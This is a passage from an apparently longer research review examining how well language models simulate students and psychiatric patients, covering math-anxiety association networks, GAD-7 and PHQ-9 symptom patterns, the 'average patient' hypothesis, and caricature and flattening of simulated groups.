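Each simulated student's profile included a gender, an age from 18 to 25, a year of study and one of five socioeconomic levels. The prompt also included a request for answers that were "original, creative, and consistent with your unique characteristics". The prompt did not mention anxiety or any attitude to math.

The study therefore tests whether higher questionnaire scores go with the same associations in models as in people, not whether a model told that it is anxious about math responds as math-anxious students do. Ciringione and colleagues obscure this difference when they write that the networks failed to predict the models' "prompted" anxiety levels, since no model was prompted to have a particular level of anxiety.

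It is also unclear what could have made the simulated students' questionnaire scores correlate with their associations. A real student brings the same history of lessons, exams and embarrassments to both tasks. For the models, the published procedure describes only a shared profile and does not mention including earlier answers in the prompt. If they were not included, chance variation in the questionnaire scores could not affect the associations, and only the profile could connect the two tasks. Almost any model would then produce weak correlations, even one that represented math anxiety accurately.

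The same reasoning may explain the correlations GPT-4o did produce. If it followed a stereotype and gave female students more math anxiety and a lower opinion of math, the two answers would be correlated across the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each gender. Ciringione and colleagues left the profile out of their analysis. Repeating the analysis among simulated students with identical profiles would show whether anything else connects the answers.

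The instructions also told people to respond as quickly as possible, which favours obvious associations, but told the models to be original and creative. A model trying to be original may avoid answering "anxiety" to many different cues, and in people those repeated answers raise the degree of "anxiety".

Ciringione and colleagues offer a broader explanation, arguing that emotional experience reorganises people's memories and that models lack this process because they learn only from patterns in text. That could be true, but the experiment does not test it well. Even a model with perfect knowledge of how anxious students associate words would probably have failed, because the prompt did not identify which students were anxious.

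### Exams, math and anxiety in a larger sample

Two follow-ups from February 2026 used GPT-oss-20b, the small open model that was also tested on the Iowa Gambling Task. Both analysed the same 994 respondents, so they are not independent. Gariboldi, Franchino and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* that 606 of the respondents were people, including high-school students, undergraduates and researchers, and 388 were simulated. The prompt was the same as before and gave no anxiety level.

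Franchino, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex networks map test anxiety and wellbeing levels in students and ChatGPT*, concentrated on test anxiety, which is worry and bodily tension about being evaluated. Even well-prepared students can have it. The researchers measured how far two words share the same associations:

overlap = number of words linked to both ÷ number of words linked to either

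If "exam" were linked to "test", "grade", "study" and "professor", and "anxiety" to "test", "grade", "fear" and "panic", two of the six linked words would be shared, giving an overlap of 0.33. In the group networks of people with high math anxiety, the overlap between "exam" and "anxiety" was above 0.13. In the simulated groups, it rarely exceeded 0.04. The researchers describe this as about three times more overlap in students than in simulations.

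The human students and the model both rated "exam" negatively, but they differed in what they connected with anxiety. The students named school, exams and grades, while the model tended to give more clinical or general words, such as "panic", "emotion" and "stress".

The comparison has a flaw that probably exaggerates the gap. Franchino and colleagues write that the model had the same set of academic cues as people, but the psychology students worked from four different lists over several years, and the model received only one of them. Some of the students' lists included "grade", "failure" and "stress", which were not on the model's list. Such cues can bring both exams and anxiety to mind, and each one that does adds a shared word to the human network.

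The simulated networks were also so small that a single shared word changes the overlap noticeably. High-scoring human psychology students linked 155 words to "exam" and 252 to "anxiety", so an overlap of 0.13 means that about 47 words were linked to both. The corresponding simulated group linked 37 and 32 words. Two words in common would give an overlap of 0.03, and a third would raise it to 0.045.

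Gariboldi and colleagues' result for "mathematics" is more convincing because it compares anxious and less anxious people. The overlap with "anxiety" was 0.13 in psychology students with high math anxiety and 0.02 to 0.04 in people with low math anxiety. The psychology students in both groups came from the same cohorts, so differences between cue lists are unlikely to explain the difference in overlap. In the simulations, the overlap stayed below 0.02, so even the simulated students who scored high on math anxiety resembled people with low math anxiety on this measure.

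A second human finding would be hard for a model to predict. Among people with high math anxiety, the words around "mathematics" were more abstract than randomly chosen words, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point concreteness scale. Neither the people with low math anxiety nor any of the simulated groups showed this. The effect is small, and the researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 while testing many words and groups. They also did not directly test whether people with high and low math anxiety differed. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to judge a model.

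In the follow-ups, high-school students with high math anxiety had more negative associations with "mathematics" than those with low math anxiety, and the same was true of the simulated students. However, the anxious high-school students framed "physics" negatively, while their simulated counterparts framed it positively.

### Prompts that do mention anxiety

Franchino and colleagues say they prompted their simulated students to approximate comparable anxiety profiles, but the prompt they published contains nothing about anxiety. *Math Education Digital Shadows for facilitating learning with LLMs* (Esposito, Tricarico and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection from the Trento group that might eventually help. It has 28,000 personas from 14 models, some imitating people and others answering as AI assistants. Each record contains an interview about math, three questionnaires, an association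 network and answers to 18 high-school math questions, with the model's confidence in each answer.

The math questions are a valuable addition because they let researchers check whether simulated students with more math anxiety also do worse, and by how much. The link is weak in people. Esposito and colleagues report that the models were overconfident and showed negative attitudes to math similar to people's. The persona data include psychological details, but the summary of the dataset does not describe personas with set levels of math anxiety or a comparison with real students at the same levels.

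*Which Type of Students can LLMs Act?* (2025) includes anxiety in the profile of one simulated student, who often feels "anxious and stressed while studying" and discusses this with an academic adviser played by another model. The researchers had a language model score how consistent the student's profile and behaviour were, and compared its scores with those of human experts. The model was good at spotting open contradictions but too strict when the student had a reasonable explanation for one. This tests whether a simulated student is believable, not whether real students with the same level of anxiety would have behaved the same way. The anxiety is also about studying in general rather than math.

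No published experiment seems to have assigned a model a level of math anxiety and then compared its associations with those of students at that level. The data from the two follow-ups are public, so the test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could put each real student's questionnaire answers into a prompt, collect the model's associations for the same cue words, and compare the network built from them with the one built from the students' associations.

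Ciringione and colleagues' human samples suggest how large the effect should be. Scoring ten points higher on the questionnaire was associated with about 0.6 more links to "anxiety" in the first sample and about one more in the second. Among the students GPT-4o simulated, it was associated with a difference of less than a tenth of a link. A model given the score might well exaggerate the effect, as happened with Tak and colleagues' fear prompt, and answer "anxiety" to half of the cue words.

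## Simulated patients with anxiety and depression

The prompts for the Trento group's simulated students never said how anxious the students were. Prompts for simulated patients usually name a condition and its severity, because therapists in training need to practise on particular kinds of cases. *The Average Patient* (2026) cites a randomised study of more than ninety novice counsellors in which sessions with simulated clients changed the counsellors' measured skill. Counsellors may therefore learn the wrong lessons if simulated clients differ from real ones.

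Developers usually check a simulated patient by asking clinicians whether the conversation seems realistic. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) turned psychiatric case records into detailed patient profiles, and two psychology experts interviewed the resulting patients. Across 30 cases, the experts rated these patients 4.50 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.83 when the same model role-played directly from the case record. The experts' first diagnosis was the intended one in 29 cases with the detailed profiles and 24 with the case records alone. But simulated patients could each seem believable and still report much the same symptoms, and an expert who rates one interview at a time would be unlikely to notice.

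*The Average Patient*, a study from the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University, compared whole groups instead. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against data from eight human samples on eight questionnaires. The two most relevant here are the GAD-7, which 31,132 adults had answered in a US health survey, and the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that 41,714 adults had answered in another. The persona prompt was a single line that named one of four severities, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression." In half of the runs, a warning that questionnaires can detect exaggeration followed the prompt. Each model completed each questionnaire 50 times per prompt, with the items in random order.

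### Two patients with the same total

People can reach the same GAD-7 total through different symptoms. In this invented example, three respondents all score 12, which counts as moderate anxiety.

| Symptom | Patient A | Patient B | Simulated patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Uncontrollable worry | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Worry about many things | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Trouble relaxing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
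| Restlessness | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Irritability | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Fear that something awful will happen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Patient A worries nearly every day but is neither restless nor irritable. Patient B worries much less and is mainly short-tempered. The simulated patient has a bit of everything. The differences between A's and B's answers add up to 10 points, although their totals are equal. The researchers averaged this sum over pairs of respondents with the same total:

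spread at a given total = average of Σ |X_k − X′_k|

X_k and X′_k are the two respondents' answers to question k, and Σ adds up the differences over all the questions.

The researchers compared each model's simulated patients with real people who had the same GAD-7 totals, because the total limits how much people's answers can differ. Only one set of answers gives a total of 0 and only one gives 21, while more than a thousand give 10. If a model's totals were too high, its patients would look too similar for that reason alone. The researchers tested separately whether a model gives the right total for a stated severity.

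### All seven symptoms of anxiety

Sixteen of the 17 models reported all seven symptoms in every response with a GAD-7 total of 12 to 19, and Grok-4.1 did so in 99% of them. Among real people with the same totals, 47% to 62% reported all seven, depending on which model's totals the researchers matched. The average patient with generalised anxiety disorder in Spitzer and colleagues' study scored between 12 and 19.

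The strength of each symptom also varied little between a model's responses. Two people with the same total in this range differed by about 5.8 points on average, while two responses from the same model differed by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Across all totals, people varied 3.9 to 10.7 times as much as the models. The models' rankings of which symptoms tend to be strongest only partly matched the human ranking, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.79.

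A clinician would probably notice nothing odd about a single simulated response, since about half of the real people in this range also report all seven symptoms. But when a simple computer program compared a real and a simulated response with the same total, it picked out the simulated one 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the program could weigh each answer option separately, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, probably because it could then detect the models' preference for the middle options.

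The researchers acknowledge that their human samples differ from the personas in population, language and how people took the questionnaires. The GAD-7 sample also comes from a general survey, not a clinic. For depression, they tested whether this matters with data from 2,359 older patients in rural China. These patients reported all nine symptoms even less often than survey respondents with the same totals (2.5%, compared with 5.0%), so the use of survey data does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers had no equivalent clinical sample for anxiety.

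### Depression scores above the stated severity

The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms, each scored on the same 0-to-3 scale, so totals run from 0 to 27. The table compares people and models with the same totals. The model figures are medians across the models with enough responses in each range.

| Total | Symptoms reported, people | Symptoms reported, models | Difference between two people | Difference between two responses from one model |
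|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 (mild) | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 10–14 (moderate) | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 15–19 (moderately severe) | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 20–27 (severe) | 8.4 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

For the same total score, the models reported more symptoms than people did. The difference was largest outside the severe range, where people can leave out more symptoms and still reach the total. One of the added symptoms was thoughts of death or self-harm, which the models reported in 60% to 100% of responses at totals of 15 to 24, compared with 43% of people in that range.

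Models told that they had mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression gave median totals of 12, 17, 21 and 25. The order is right, but the first three totals are above the ranges for their labels. Without the warning about exaggeration, 61% to 100% of each model's responses to these three labels were above the stated range. With the warning, the median share fell from 87% to 51%.

A model might have read "mild depression" as a diagnosis, and people with a diagnosis of depression usually score at least 10. To test this, the researchers removed the label and described only a mild effect on daily life. The two models they tested still scored above the mild range in 94% and 98% of responses, so the label does not fully explain the high scores.

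These prompts made the gap between mild and severe patients too small, because the mild totals are about 5 points above the middle of their range and the severe totals only 1.5 points above the middle of theirs. By contrast, the fear prompts and risk personas made the differences between groups too large.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, found an even stronger version of this. Six models played five patients from published case reports and completed an eating disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. For the most severe patient, the models' averages of 4.91 to 5.68 were close to the real score of 5.25. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, but the models gave 4.08 to 5.37. The four models that also played a healthy person scored close to 0. Haase and colleagues call the gap between health and severe illness the "missing middle".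 It arose mostly because the models reported near-maximum concern about weight and body shape for every patient, although their answers about dieting varied with the case.

Models can exaggerate symptoms even when the prompt contains no diagnosis. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four models complete an eight-item version of the PHQ-9 as people described by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points above those of the corresponding groups in a national survey, and differences between racial groups mostly shrank or disappeared. Part of the excess may be reasonable, because the prompts suggested a clinical assessment and people who attend one tend to have more symptoms. About half of the excess remained when Keough compared the scores with those of primary care patients instead.

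Among 14,400 responses from simulated people who were not transgender, 18% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of adults. None scored 20 or more, as about one adult in 170 does, so the high averages did not come from very ill patients. A service that used these simulations to plan its staffing would expect far too many patients and no severe cases.

In Keough's study, two runs of the same prompt fell into different severity categories about a third of the time, although their scores differed by less than 2 points on average. Many scores were close to the cut-off of 10, so a small change was enough to move a patient across it. This result can therefore be reconciled with Haase and colleagues' finding that 30% of their questionnaire items received an identical answer in all 50 runs.

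### Answering as the average patient

The researchers behind *The Average Patient* propose that a model gives, for every question, the answer it takes to be typical of people with the stated condition and severity. This is the average-patient hypothesis. Told that it is a moderately depressed person, a model would answer "more than half the days" (2 points) to most questions, because that is its idea of moderate depression. Formally, there is a typical level ℓ_k for each question k such that

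P(X_k = ℓ_k) ≥ 1 − ε

Let ε be the largest chance that any one answer departs from its typical level, and suppose it is 0.05 on the GAD-7. The chances of a departure add up to at most 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, so all seven answers are at their typical levels at least 65% of the time. If every typical level is at least 1, the model reports all seven symptoms at least that often. Two responses differ by at most 2.1 points on average.

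On the PHQ-9, answering every question with 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe would give totals of 9, 18 and 27. The observed medians were 12, 17 and 25, which are close to those totals for moderate and severe depression but less so for mild. On the GAD-7, answering this way would give 7, 14 and 21, which fall within the ranges for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. A researcher who checked only the totals might therefore not notice if the simulated anxious patients all had the same symptoms.

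The researchers tested the hypothesis more directly by asking ten models one PHQ-9 item at a time and recording the probability of each answer. The most likely answer matched the stated severity for 63% to 85% of items, so assuming the same level for every item is a good approximation but not exact. The models also typically rate some symptoms at zero. On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, fainting appeared in 21% of the models' responses, compared with 76% of responses from people with the same total scores, although most other symptoms appeared more often in the models' responses. The models seem to caricature the condition by leaving out symptoms that do not fit the usual picture of it.

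Across the questionnaires with enough responses to compare, people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as those of models with the same total scores. The gap was smallest on a six-item questionnaire about post-traumatic stress and largest on the PHQ-9, where GPT-5.2's answers varied least among the models.

### How much variety a prompt can supply

It may seem unfair to expect a population's worth of variety from one line of text. Keough declined to compare the models' variance with the population's for this reason, since a fixed description never asks a model to produce differences between people. The researchers behind *The Average Patient* turned this objection into a formula, which they call the information budget:

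H(X) ≤ I(P;X) + Σ H(X_k|P)

X is a simulated patient's complete set of answers, X_k is the answer to question k, and P is the persona prompt. H is entropy, which measures variety in bits. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 2 if four outcomes are equally likely. H(X) is the variety among whole sets of answers, and I(P;X) is the amount of information the answers give about the prompt. H(X_k|P) is the variety left in the answer to question k when the prompt is fixed, and Σ sums this over all questions.

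The inequality follows in two steps. The variety in the answers equals the variety due to differences between prompts plus the variety that remains under a fixed prompt. The variety under a fixed prompt cannot exceed the sum of the variety in each question's answers under that prompt, because any link between answers reduces the number of likely combinations.

If a prompt names one of four severities, it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the mutual information between the prompt and the answers, I(P;X), is at most 2 bits however the model responds. If each of the seven GAD-7 answers has 0.5 bits of variety left when the prompt is fixed, the full set of answers has at most 2 + 7 × 0.5 = 5.5 bits. That equals the variety of about 45 equally likely sets of answers, out of 16,384 possible sets.

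The assumed 0.5 bits is realistic, since single answers on the PHQ-9 averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits in the models, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits in people with the same total scores. For a single severity, the models therefore have the equivalent of at most 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 for people.

The formula always holds, so it can't show on its own that models imitate patients badly. It sets an upper limit, and models don't come close to it when a prompt contains more information. The researchers took 400 client descriptions from CACTUS, a published system for simulating counselling clients. These carry up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently, but the models' answers didn't reflect all of it. Only 43% to 68% of their sets of PHQ-9 answers were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people with the same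 total scores.

When the researchers altered the models' answers at random until they varied as much as people's, most of the covariation between symptoms disappeared. Among people with the same total score, for example, poor sleep and tiredness tend to occur together, while those with poor concentration tend to have less low mood. The models reproduced such patterns only weakly, and the added noise removed almost all of what they had reproduced. This analysis covers only depression, so it doesn't show whether models capture how worry and restlessness occur together.

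### People told to fake an injury

Haase and colleagues noted that they had no clinicians or actors play the same patients, so anyone who imitates an illness might exaggerate it too. *The Average Patient* partly addresses this with public data from a study by Irena Boskovic and Luciano Giromini. University students rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Of the students, 69 had suffered a psychological or physical injury, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but were told to fake an injury to get a tuition deduction. The 17 models played all three roles.

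Students who faked an injury answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference within the margin of error. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often, and GPT-4.1 never gave it. A program did no better than chance at telling fakers from injured students, but it could distinguish 16 of the 17 models from injured students. That test was weak, however, because it matched each model to only 14 to 24 different injured students.

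The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Many of the models' totals were high, and injured students with high totals rarely answer "not at all" either. In percentage points, only one model fell short of the injured students by significantly more than the fakers did. In odds, which suit rare answers better, every model was further from the injured students than the fakers were. By this measure, the fakers also used "not at all" slightly less often than the injured students did (an odds ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.26 or less for the models), so people exaggerate in the same direction as the models, but much less.

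People who faked an injury did not score higher than injured students, but 15 of the 17 models raised both their total score and their share of "extremely" answers when told to fake. When the models played honest patients, a standard index of exaggeration flagged none of the patients simulated by 14 of the models. The index detects extreme answers to questions about rare symptoms, whereas the models reported too many symptoms at a moderate level.

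The researchers acknowledge that this is a single study of injuries, and anxiety might give different results. The people faking an injury had not had it, so people can give a realistic pattern of answers without having experienced the condition. But they would have known what it is like to sleep badly or spend a week worrying, and may have drawn on that.

### Richer prompts, larger models and reasoning

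The researchers tried several ways to make simulated patients more varied. The table shows the resulting variation on the PHQ-9 for seven models, as a percentage of the variation among real people with the same total scores.

| Prompt | Median variation |
|---|---|
| One-line persona | 16% |
| With a biography | 23% |
| With a statement that patients differ | 29% |
| Target total instead of a severity | 35% |
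| Client descriptions from CACTUS | 39% |
| Personas from TalkDep | 41% |
| With five real people's answers as examples | 48% |

TalkDep is a set of 12 detailed depression personas written with clinical psychologists. The most effective change was the only one that showed the model how real people had filled in the form. Biographies also added information, but it covered names, jobs and stressful events, and little of it affected the pattern of symptoms. Haase and colleagues similarly found that the choice between a full case history and a shorter prompt with just a diagnosis, basic details and symptom counts explained only 1% of the variance in scores.

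Models given the published personas also varied less than people on the GAD-7. A simple program could not tell GPT-4.1's answers as the TalkDep patients from real people's answers, yet real people varied 2.6 times as much. The program assessed each response separately, as the experts did in Mohammadi and colleagues' study, so it could miss a lack of variety in the group.

Responses from larger models were no more varied. Two GPT-4.1 responses with the same total score differed by 0.9 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano and about 7.3 for people. The study did not include the strongest models available in late 2026, but nothing in it suggests that greater ability alone would solve the problem.

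Step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's totals without making its answers more like those of people with the same totals. Its PHQ-9 total matched the stated severity in at least 98% of responses, up from 52%, but it still reported all seven GAD-7 symptoms in at least 99% of responses.

### Giving the patient a real person's symptoms

Therapists meet patients in conversation, so the researchers also ran interviews. An interviewer asked nine fixed questions, one for each PHQ-9 symptom, and a second model then rated the symptoms from the transcript. When the prompt gave only a severity level, the rater found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in 97.5% to 100% of interviews. Among real people with the same total scores, the range was 49% to 85%.

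The researchers then gave five models a real person's PHQ-9 answers from the survey as private background and told them not to recite the answers. This restored half to two thirds of the variation among the real profiles. The average difference between two interviews with the same total rose from 0.4–1.0 points to 3.3–4.9 points. Artificial profiles from a statistical model of the survey data worked almost as well, which could help where privacy rules prevent the use of real answers. However, the statistical model does not capture how bodily symptoms tend to occur together.

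Much of the remaining loss came from mild symptoms. If the profile said that a symptom had occurred on "several days", the rater usually scored it too high. Five graduate students who read 64 of the transcripts also scored such symptoms too high 75% of the time, compared with 91% for the rater on the same transcripts. The error therefore came partly from the simulated patients, who had described mild problems in words that made them sound worse. The students had no clinical training, and experienced clinicians might have allowed for the wording.

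Real profiles make simulated patients more useful for training, but any match with real patients' symptoms then comes from the human data, which the model only puts into words. A researcher therefore could not use such a patient to find out which symptoms anxious people have. The interviews were also about depression, and nobody has yet repeated them with real GAD-7 profiles.

The researchers used the TalkDep and CACTUS descriptions without the software that normally manages the conversation, and they caution that complete systems may behave differently. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested two complete systems with seven models and compared them with conversations involving real depressed patients. The simulated patients still varied less than the real ones. They wrote longer messages with a richer vocabulary, and they moved steadily from negative to positive emotions,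 while the real patients were more often neutral and their emotions changed in less uniform ways. A trainee who saw every client's mood improve within 16 exchanges might overestimate their skill. The choice of system affected realism more than the size of the model did.

### Testing an assessment program on simulated patients

Developers also use simulated patients to test programs that assess people's mental health. *The Average Patient* tested its interviewer and rater together as one such program. When the patients had real profiles, the program placed 42% to 61% of them in the correct severity range. When the prompt stated only a severity, its apparent accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%, mostly because the patients described more severe depression than the prompt specified. A developer who saw only the lower figures might try to fix a program that was working reasonably well. The researchers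 tested only their own program, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

The uniform patients also made it impossible to test whether the program could recognise that a symptom was absent. With real profiles, the program was right about the presence or absence of 96% to 98% of symptoms, while a program that always reported every symptom would have been right about 81%. With patients who had only a stated severity, almost every symptom was present, so always reporting every symptom would have scored just as well as the program did.

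Training a simple model on the simulated PHQ-9 answers caused a more dangerous error. The researchers trained it to predict suicidal thoughts from the other eight symptoms, then tested it on real people. Among those with totals of 5 to 9 on the eight symptoms, it predicted that 0.4% would report such thoughts, but 6.3% did. Among those with totals of 15 to 19, it predicted 73%, but 38.5% did. Suicidal thoughts were nearly universal among simulated patients with severe depression and almost absent among those with mild depression, so the model would have missed most of the mildly depressed people who had such thoughts.

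## Simulated samples, stereotypes and missing variety

A simulated sample can exaggerate the differences between groups (caricature) or lose those within them (flattening), and either fault can occur without the other. Suppose that anxious people average 6 out of 10 on a measure of worry and calm people average 4, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. If a model's anxious and calm respondents average 8 and 2 with the same standard deviation, the model caricatures the groups but keeps their variety. If every anxious respondent scores 6 and every calm one scores 4, it flattens the groups without caricaturing them. The simulated patients with depression showed flattening, but the gap between mild and severe cases was too small, which is the opposite of caricature. A milder persona prompt might therefore correct caricature without restoring variety.

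### Measuring caricature without human data

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed an early measure of caricature in *CoMPosT* (context, model, persona and topic). They had GPT-4 write online comments and interview answers as 15 personas, such as a Hispanic person, a conservative or just "a person", with 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

By their definition, a caricature has to pass two tests. The texts must differ recognisably from those of the plain "person" on the same topic, which the researchers checked by training a simple program to tell them apart. The texts must also exaggerate, which here means dwelling on the persona at the expense of the topic. To measure this, the researchers generated two further sets of texts, one by the plain "person" on the topic and one by the persona with no topic at all. They converted the words that distinguish these sets into embeddings,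 lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. The embeddings define a line from "about the topic" to "about the persona", and each group of texts has an average position on it:

exaggeration = (s − t) ÷ (p − t)

Here s is the position of the texts being tested, t is the position of the plain person's texts on the topic, and p is the position of the persona's texts without a topic. A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as anybody would. A score of 1 means it writes as if it had been given no topic. For an anxious persona commenting on laptops, a score near 1 would mean the comments were mostly about being anxious.

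The program distinguished every persona from the plain person more often than chance, and in the interviews its accuracy averaged over 95%. In the online comments, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated, and the personas of men and women were the least. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. When the topic was computers and electronics, the non-binary persona wrote mainly about identity and activism, while the plain person wrote about computers.

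Cheng and colleagues used no human texts, so their caricature score cannot show whether GPT-4 exaggerates relative to real people. Some real groups may well bring up their identity more than others. The score also misses some stereotypes. When given no topic, GPT-4 writing as a woman described being happy with her new vacuum cleaner, yet the woman persona had one of the lowest caricature scores.

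### Members of a group and outsiders who imitate them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) added the human comparison in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 groups defined by ethnicity, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same open-ended questions from the perspective of each group, with 100 responses per group and question.

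The researchers then tested whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations of them. They used six measures of similarity, based on shared words, embeddings and a multiple-choice summary of each answer. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per group for the question of what it is like to belong to the group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

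How often the models resembled outsiders depended on both the group and the question. On political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per group, they did so in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and 15 for White people. When the models judged whether a message was toxic, the assigned identity made little difference and the pattern disappeared.

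Speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said in one answer that it could not fully see the pictures of crowds at the border. This is how an outsider might imitate a blind person. Sighted people may imagine that blindness affects every opinion in this way, but blind people have little reason to bring it up.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the training text is the cause. Writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders. The researchers did not examine the training text, but one of their experiments fits this explanation. When they replaced the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group, the answers usually moved closer to those of group members, perhaps because people's names appear alongside what they write about themselves.

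To test for flattening, the researchers measured how many unusual words and word pairs each answer contained, how far apart the answers' embeddings were by two measures, and how many of the five multiple-choice categories the answers covered. All four models' answers were less varied than people's on almost every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered three of the five categories.

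Making the model's choice of words more random did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 matched people on unusual words, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. It still fell short on the other three measures.

### From identity groups to anxious people

Flattening probably also occurs in groups defined by a trait, as the uniform simulated patients with anxiety and depression suggest. Testing for it in these groups requires a different method, because psychologists use questionnaire scores to select highly anxious people, so the members of the group necessarily have similar scores. A fair test has to measure how they differ in their other answers, or compare people with the same total score, as *The Average Patient* did.

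It is less certain that a model told it is anxious will also answer as an outsider would. Anxious people often describe their own anxiety in the first person, so a model may have learned much from them. Its training text also includes textbooks and novels about anxious people, and nobody has established which source influences its answers most.

Outsiders also know more about anxiety than sighted people know about blindness, because almost everyone has been anxious. The students who faked an injury answered much like injured students, at least in their pattern of symptoms. If calm people can imitate anxious people equally well, it hardly matters which group a model resembles. Wang and colleagues checked that members and outsiders wrote differently before comparing the models with them, and a study of anxiety would have to do the same. It could ask people with low STICSA scores to answer as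 a very anxious person would, then compare their answers and the model's with those of people who score high.

### Personas built from survey participants

Research on personality questionnaires also tests how traits vary together, which the identity studies did not do. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a Big Five questionnaire and eight related scales. The models answered as 150 generic personas, each described in four or five everyday sentences, and as 1,000 personas with the age, sex, occupation and similar details of real participants in a British survey. The survey's 123,828 complete responses were the human reference sample. Each item went in a separate request at temperature 0, so only the persona could link one answer to another.

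With the demographic personas, both models' average answers leaned towards the socially desirable end of every trait, including low neuroticism. The answers clustered around 2 and 4, and few were at the extremes of the scale.

Items meant to measure the same trait agreed too little, and only three or four of the 13 scales reached the usual standard of consistency. Yet the five traits tended to correlate with one another more than they do in people. GPT-4 did better with the everyday descriptions. Its answers were consistent within each scale and distributed much as people's are, although the correlations between traits were still too high.

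Petrov and colleagues also compared each demographic persona's trait scores with those of the real person behind it. The error averaged about 0.6 points per trait and was larger for people high in neuroticism. They write in one figure caption that the models are worse at representing people who are "emotionally stable", meaning low in neuroticism. This appears to be a slip, because they report a positive correlation between error and neuroticism in the same caption, consistent with the results and discussion.

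The personas contained no trait scores, so the models had no information about who was neurotic. The larger error for neurotic people therefore does not show that the models are wrong about what such people are like. If a model gave everyone a neuroticism score of about 2.3, it would be off by 0.3 for someone who scored 2 and by 2.2 for someone who scored 4.5. Any model that rates most people as calm will make its largest errors on anxious people, unless the prompt identifies them.

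### Simulated Spanish students

Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* They had GPT-4o invent 826 students with the same age and gender distribution as a real sample from Spain, write a short description of each, and complete a questionnaire as that student. The questionnaire, a short version of one by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, has four scales of six yes-or-no items, each scored from 0 to 6. The psychoticism scale measures impulsiveness and difficulty following rules. The lie scale measures how much people present themselves too favourably, and in the Spanish version a lower score means they do so more.

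| Scale | Real students, mean (standard deviation) | Simulated students, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 (1.83) | 2.21 (2.67) |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 (1.85) | 3.28 (2.33) |
| Psychoticism | 1.71 (1.20) | 1.04 (1.05) |
| Lie (low = more favourable self-portrait) | 3.29 (1.61) | 0.61 (0.60) |

All four averages differ significantly. The simulated students were much less outgoing and somewhat more neurotic than the real ones, and almost all of them gave implausibly virtuous descriptions of themselves.

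The simulated students' scores varied too little on the lie scale but too much on extraversion and neuroticism. The larger spread does not necessarily contradict the evidence of flattening, because scores clustered at both extremes also produce a large standard deviation. The extraversion scores averaged 2.21 on a scale from 0 to 6, so their standard deviation could not exceed about 2.9, even if every student scored either 0 or 6. It was 2.67, close to that limit, so most of the simulated students must have been outgoing on nearly every item or on hardly any. Real students are more often in between.

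Most of this variation could arise without the descriptions. When GPT-4o completed the Spanish questionnaire 100 times with no persona, its neuroticism scores had a standard deviation of 2.22, almost as large as the 2.33 across 826 students. Each time, the model seems to pick a type of person more or less at random and then answer consistently as that type.

The researchers did not report correlations between the four scales, so their study doesn't show how the traits vary together. Answers to the extraversion items were almost perfectly consistent (0.97, where 1 is the maximum). Petrov's team found the opposite problem with their demographic personas. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o seems to have received the whole questionnaire at once, which let it keep its answers consistent.

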